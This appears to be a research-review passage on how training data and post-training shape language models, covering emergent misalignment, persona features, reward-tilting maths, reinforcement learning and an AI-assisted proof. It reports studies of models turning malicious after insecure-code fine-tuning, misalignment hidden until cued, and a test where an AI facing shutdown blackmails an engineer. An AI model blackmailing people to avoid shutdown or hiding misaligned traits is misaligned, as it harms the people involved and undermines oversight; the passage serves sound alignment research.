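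Two controls described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) help to explain this effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The change therefore depends on both the insecure code and the context that makes it harmful or harmless.

We would expect this difference if the model infers what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to slip a security hole into someone's program.

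| Examples of insecure code | Malicious, if nobody asked for the holes | Malicious, if a teacher asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |

A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a security class, so training examples with that context provide no evidence about the Assistant's character. Gradient descent can have an effect similar to Bayes' rule, though fine-tuning does not literally apply it. When the 6,000 answers contain insecure code without such a reason, making the Assistant more malicious raises the probability of all of them, so the gradient steps from different examples push in the same direction.

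*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's hidden vectors before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that became more active in misaligned models. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in fine-tuned models reduced them, so the feature helps cause the misalignment.

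*Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on a similar direction in their hidden vectors. According to that work, a general change of character gives a lower loss on the fine-tuning data and is more stable than a change limited to the narrow task. The general direction also affects predictions of ordinary pretraining text more, so it may already matter before fine-tuning.

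Different kinds of flawed training data tend to produce different kinds of bad behaviour, so a single villainous character cannot explain all of it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful actions. It also points out that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models and datasets, so nobody has properly tested them against each other.

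Good examples in pretraining may not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether their aligned documents would prevent it and found that they did not.

Later training on good answers can hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when it was given a system prompt about coding, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. As with the preference for wolves, a test without the cues from training can miss the trait.

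### Stories and reasons

Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an AI about to be shut down learns of an engineer's affair and can use it for blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the bad behaviour occurred largely because post-training had not covered such situations, rather than because it had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with tools.

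One hypothesis is that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it with an AI character like those in the science fiction in its training data. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. With another name, the model seems to have relied less on the character it had learned in post-training.

To try to change these expectations, the researchers then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

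They also compared examples of good actions with examples that explain the reasons for those actions. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of dilemma.

| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in dilemmas like those in the test | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | About 3% |
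| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises people who face dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most informative, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit than models trained on cases like those in the test, which suggests that training on advice changed more than its response to one kind of scenario. The quality of the explanations also mattered a lot, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

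These results are more encouraging than OpenAI's, but the two experiments used different documents, tests and later training. Anthropic's documents described the intended character in detail and gave reasons, while OpenAI's mostly showed AIs choosing between two actions. On blackmail, one of the few tests the experiments shared, OpenAI's copy trained on aligned documents did behave better than its copy trained on misaligned ones.

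A model can learn about a character without acting as that character. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model.

Seven months later, Lindsey, at the same company, gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues evaluated their best methods on a limited set of tests, and their first attempt showed that training on good actions can achieve little. Even a method that trains a model on advice and improves its behaviour in blackmail tests may fail in situations that nobody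 has thought to test.

### Social and political attitudes

The same mechanism should apply to attitudes unrelated to AI safety. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training mostly ignores. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent organisations and AI assistants consider, but never stated that the model should care about animals.

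The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers. It also showed more compassion for humans, although the documents were about animals. But its advantage over the question-and-answer model disappeared after both had trained on 5,000 unrelated examples of following instructions.

The comparison between the two formats is weak. The documents provided 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the documents may have worked better only because there was more text. The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have given higher grades to reasoning like its own. The experiment does show that documents can change a model's attitude without instructing it to adopt the new one.

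Whether a model copies, softens or exaggerates a political skew depends partly on how an operator uses it. Suppose 60% of relevant passages in a corpus favour a policy and 40% oppose it. A calibrated base model with no other clues should favour the policy in 60% of its samples, which copies the skew. If a single token expresses the choice, a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 69%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%.

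Clues in a prompt about who is speaking can affect a model's output more than the average view in its training data. A prompt that resembles a party newsletter should produce that party's views, and a prompt for an assistant should produce the views that the model has learned to associate with assistants. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a finding that Chinese models tend to express American centre-left positions, except on censored topics. This could be because developers in both countries train on much of the same web text, but political tests of finished models cannot separate the effect of that text from the effect of post-training.

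Experiments that change the corpus are better evidence, and they show that the share of a corpus expressing an attitude is a poor guide to how strongly the model will express it. In Tice and colleagues' base models, about five billion tokens of misaligned documents raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 percentage points, while the same amount of aligned documents lowered it by 36. When the misaligned documents came only at the end of training, a tenth as many tokens raised the rate by 29 points.

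## How far does post-training move a model from its data?

Post-training adds data in the form of demonstrations, raters' choices between responses, and rewards. A reward is a number that a person, another model or a program gives to one of the model's own answers. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, far less than a page of text, but training on these rewards can make some of the answers a model already produces much more common.

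### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, r(y) the reward for it, and q(y) its probability after training. If training maximised only the average reward, the best model would give nothing but top-scoring answers, however odd they were. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p),

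where β sets the strength of the penalty. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two parts merge into one sum:

−β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z − β KL(q‖q*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so q* is the best solution. Under q*, the probability of an answer is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β).

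*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result in a different way and describes it as an exponential tilt of the base model. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

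In the toy corpus, suppose "grey" earns a reward of 1 and the other words earn nothing.

| β | "blue" | "grey" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.405 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.649 | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.932 | 0.009 |

"Blue" remains seven times as probable as "green" throughout, because both receive the same reward. Whenever outputs receive the same reward, their relative probabilities continue to reflect their frequencies in the corpus.

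A word with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. The softmax never gives an exact zero, so in practice any word can become likely, but a rarer word needs a larger reward. To reach 50%, a word that starts at one in a million needs a reward about 13.8β higher than its competitors' rewards. An answer that starts at 10⁻³⁰ needs a reward about 69β higher.

For answers with many tokens, *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives a version that works one token at a time. It replaces the reward with an "advantage", which measures how much a token improves the model's prospects. In the toy example with β at 0.5, the prospects before the word are β log Z, or 0.412, so "grey" has an advantage of 0.588. Multiplying 0.2 by exp(0.588/0.5) gives 0.649 again.

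### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula covers every possible answer, but a training program scores only the answers it samples, often fewer than a hundred per prompt. A very rare answer will probably not be sampled, in which case its reward has no effect.

Training can also reduce variety among equally good answers. If "grey" and "green" both earn a reward of 1, the formula keeps their probabilities at two to one. But a gradient step on the average reward alone raises the logit of "grey" by 0.14η and that of "green" by only 0.07η, because "grey" comes up twice as often. The gap between them widens with further training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to this objective. According to the paper, the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

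A third problem is that a network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a pass-or-fail reward with a small β, for which the ideal model would produce all the valid answers in their original proportions. If the network can't do this but can produce one valid answer every time, training tends towards that single answer. This qualitative prediction from theory implies that a penalty designed to preserve the base model may not preserve its variety.

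### How a mild preference becomes a near-certainty

Direct preference optimisation rearranges the formula, treating β log [q(y)/p(y)] as the reward for an answer, and adjusts the model until the rewards fit the raters' choices. Suppose the base model is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, and raters choose the first 60% of the time. In the standard model of preferences, this corresponds to a reward gap of log (0.6/0.4), or 0.4055. With β at 0.1, the odds of the first phrasing rise by a factor of exp(4.055), or about 58, so the model uses it 98% of the time.

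Preference training can therefore remove most of the variety in a model's answers even when only a slight majority of raters share a preference. The same arithmetic may help explain why this training tends to make models overconfident. Real training usually stops before it reaches this solution, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Exceeding the people in the data

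A low sampling temperature can exaggerate a majority even without post-training. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so "blue" rises from 0.70 to 0.49/0.54, or about 0.91, while "grey" falls from 0.20 to 0.07 and "green" from 0.10 to 0.02. The reward formula gives the same result if β is 1 and the reward for each word is the logarithm of its own probability, so lowering the temperature has the same effect as rewarding the model for words that already have high probability.

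Making the most common answer in the data even more likely improves a model's output when that answer is right. Suppose each chess player in the data finds the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among four worse moves. A model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. It does so 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always with greedy decoding. At these lower-randomness settings, the model plays this position better than anyone in its data, because the players choose the best move more often than any single mistake.

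In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained several chess models on the games of human players, and with low-temperature sampling the models played better than those players. The paper also reports evidence of this effect in question answering.

The effect depends on players making different errors. If 55% of players fall for the same trap and 45% avoid it, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of bad moves to 60%. Lowering the temperature also can't produce a move that no player in the data would consider. Zhang and colleagues say their results show only "denoising of errors", not new abstract reasoning.

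### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produces much larger gains than changing the sampling temperature. Some researchers think this training only makes a model more reliable at problems the base model could already solve sometimes, while others think it creates new abilities.

Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

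| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model solves more problems if it has enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

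With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues took the hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved and read the solutions that reached the right answer. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

Further results support the first camp. On a competition exam, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although this comparison covered only two problems. Over one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

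Lost variety explains only part of the crossover. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. These runs left out the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the base model during training. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, though one would expect it to help.

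*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a small drop equal to one problem on a 30-problem exam.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), by measuring how many directions the final hidden vectors effectively use. If the vectors vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in others, the measure is 100. In a Llama-based model with 8 billion weights, training on demonstrations and then preferences raised this number, and reinforcement learning lowered it. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better on a mathematics test than it had before reinforcement learning when allowed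 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when allowed 256.

This fits the idea that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on fewer approaches, but the evidence is correlational, and the measure does not directly test how varied the outputs are. Preference training increased the number of directions, yet it can still make answers more alike, as in the example of the two phrasings.

### When sharper steps add up to something new

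The second camp points to problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem where a model gets each step right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.168, about seventy times as high.

In one study, researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four artificial systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models learned to solve problems they had previously failed, although their training included no multi-step examples. Their success rate on a problem correlated strongly with the product of their success rates on its steps (0.69 to 0.96, depending on the case). Some individual skills got worse, because training improves the average reward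 but not necessarily every skill.

Much of the dispute is about how many attempts the base model should get. Wang and colleagues count an ability as new if the base model fails every one of a large number of attempts, such as 128. By that standard, the base model probably can't solve the five-step problem, since it has only a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 91%, and Yue and colleagues would say that the base model could solve it all along.

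The distinction stops mattering in practice for long tasks. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 30% of the time completes the whole task about 7 times in 10²⁷ attempts. If training raises each step to 98%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could sometimes get each step right, but nobody could have obtained the complete answer by sampling from it.

Wang and colleagues also cite 2025 studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills in ways the base models could not. Those studies found large gains in pass@k on artificial tasks, where researchers can separate the basic skills from their combinations.

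Plain reinforcement learning does have one clear limit. In the common method GRPO, the program samples a group of answers to a prompt and gives each one the score

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores about 2.65 and the others score −0.38, so training favours the correct one. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 0.0024, all eight answers fail in 98% of groups.

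Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past this limit with a few demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

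The teacher's solutions are new data, so this result supports both views. On average, reinforcement learning alone did not widen the range of problems these models could solve, but adding a very small amount of outside text did. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. They thought larger training runs, or tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might also produce new abilities. Results from small models and short runs are weak evidence of how far the much longer training of today's leading models has moved them from their data.

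### A proof that was in no corpus

Language models can help produce results that nobody has written down, so the common claim that they can only recombine their training data is wrong if it means they can't do this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

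The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that further checks found no errors, including checks of a 76,000-line version posted five days after the original.

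Much of the material in the proof came from existing mathematics. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude presumably learned most of this in training. But the timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. That result was probably too recent to be in Claude's training data, so Claude must have got it from the context.

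Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already, but nobody had combined them in this way.

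Human guidance also mattered. Alpöge combined two ideas from a simpler problem and steered the work to a setting where they might apply to the real one. Then, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres notes that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. These models therefore don't generally need expert guidance to produce new mathematics, though it may have been necessary for a problem this hard.

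It is unclear how many approaches Alpöge and Claude tried and abandoned. Checking matters because the proof is so long. If a model wrote each line correctly with probability 0.9999, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would be about 10⁻⁷³⁸. If a program checks each piece as the model writes it, the model only has to redo about 1,700 faulty lines. People could not have done this checking, since a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof.

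A checker also adds information that the corpus does not contain, because it identifies which of a model's new attempts are correct. A model that keeps the successful attempts and builds on them can move far from its data, even if its training made each step fairly likely.

The weaker claim, that models build new results from parts they have learned, is probably true, but this hardly limits them. Human proofs also combine known methods, and according to Rubinstein the Lean proof rests on only three standard axioms. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry is similar. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human should get credit for the solution.

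The proof doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because researchers outside Anthropic can't run Claude's base model thousands of times to see what it could already do, and no number of attempts would produce a proof this long in one piece. The proof also doesn't show that models can go equally far beyond their data in other fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof, so a model planning one has to rely much more on what people have written about weddings.
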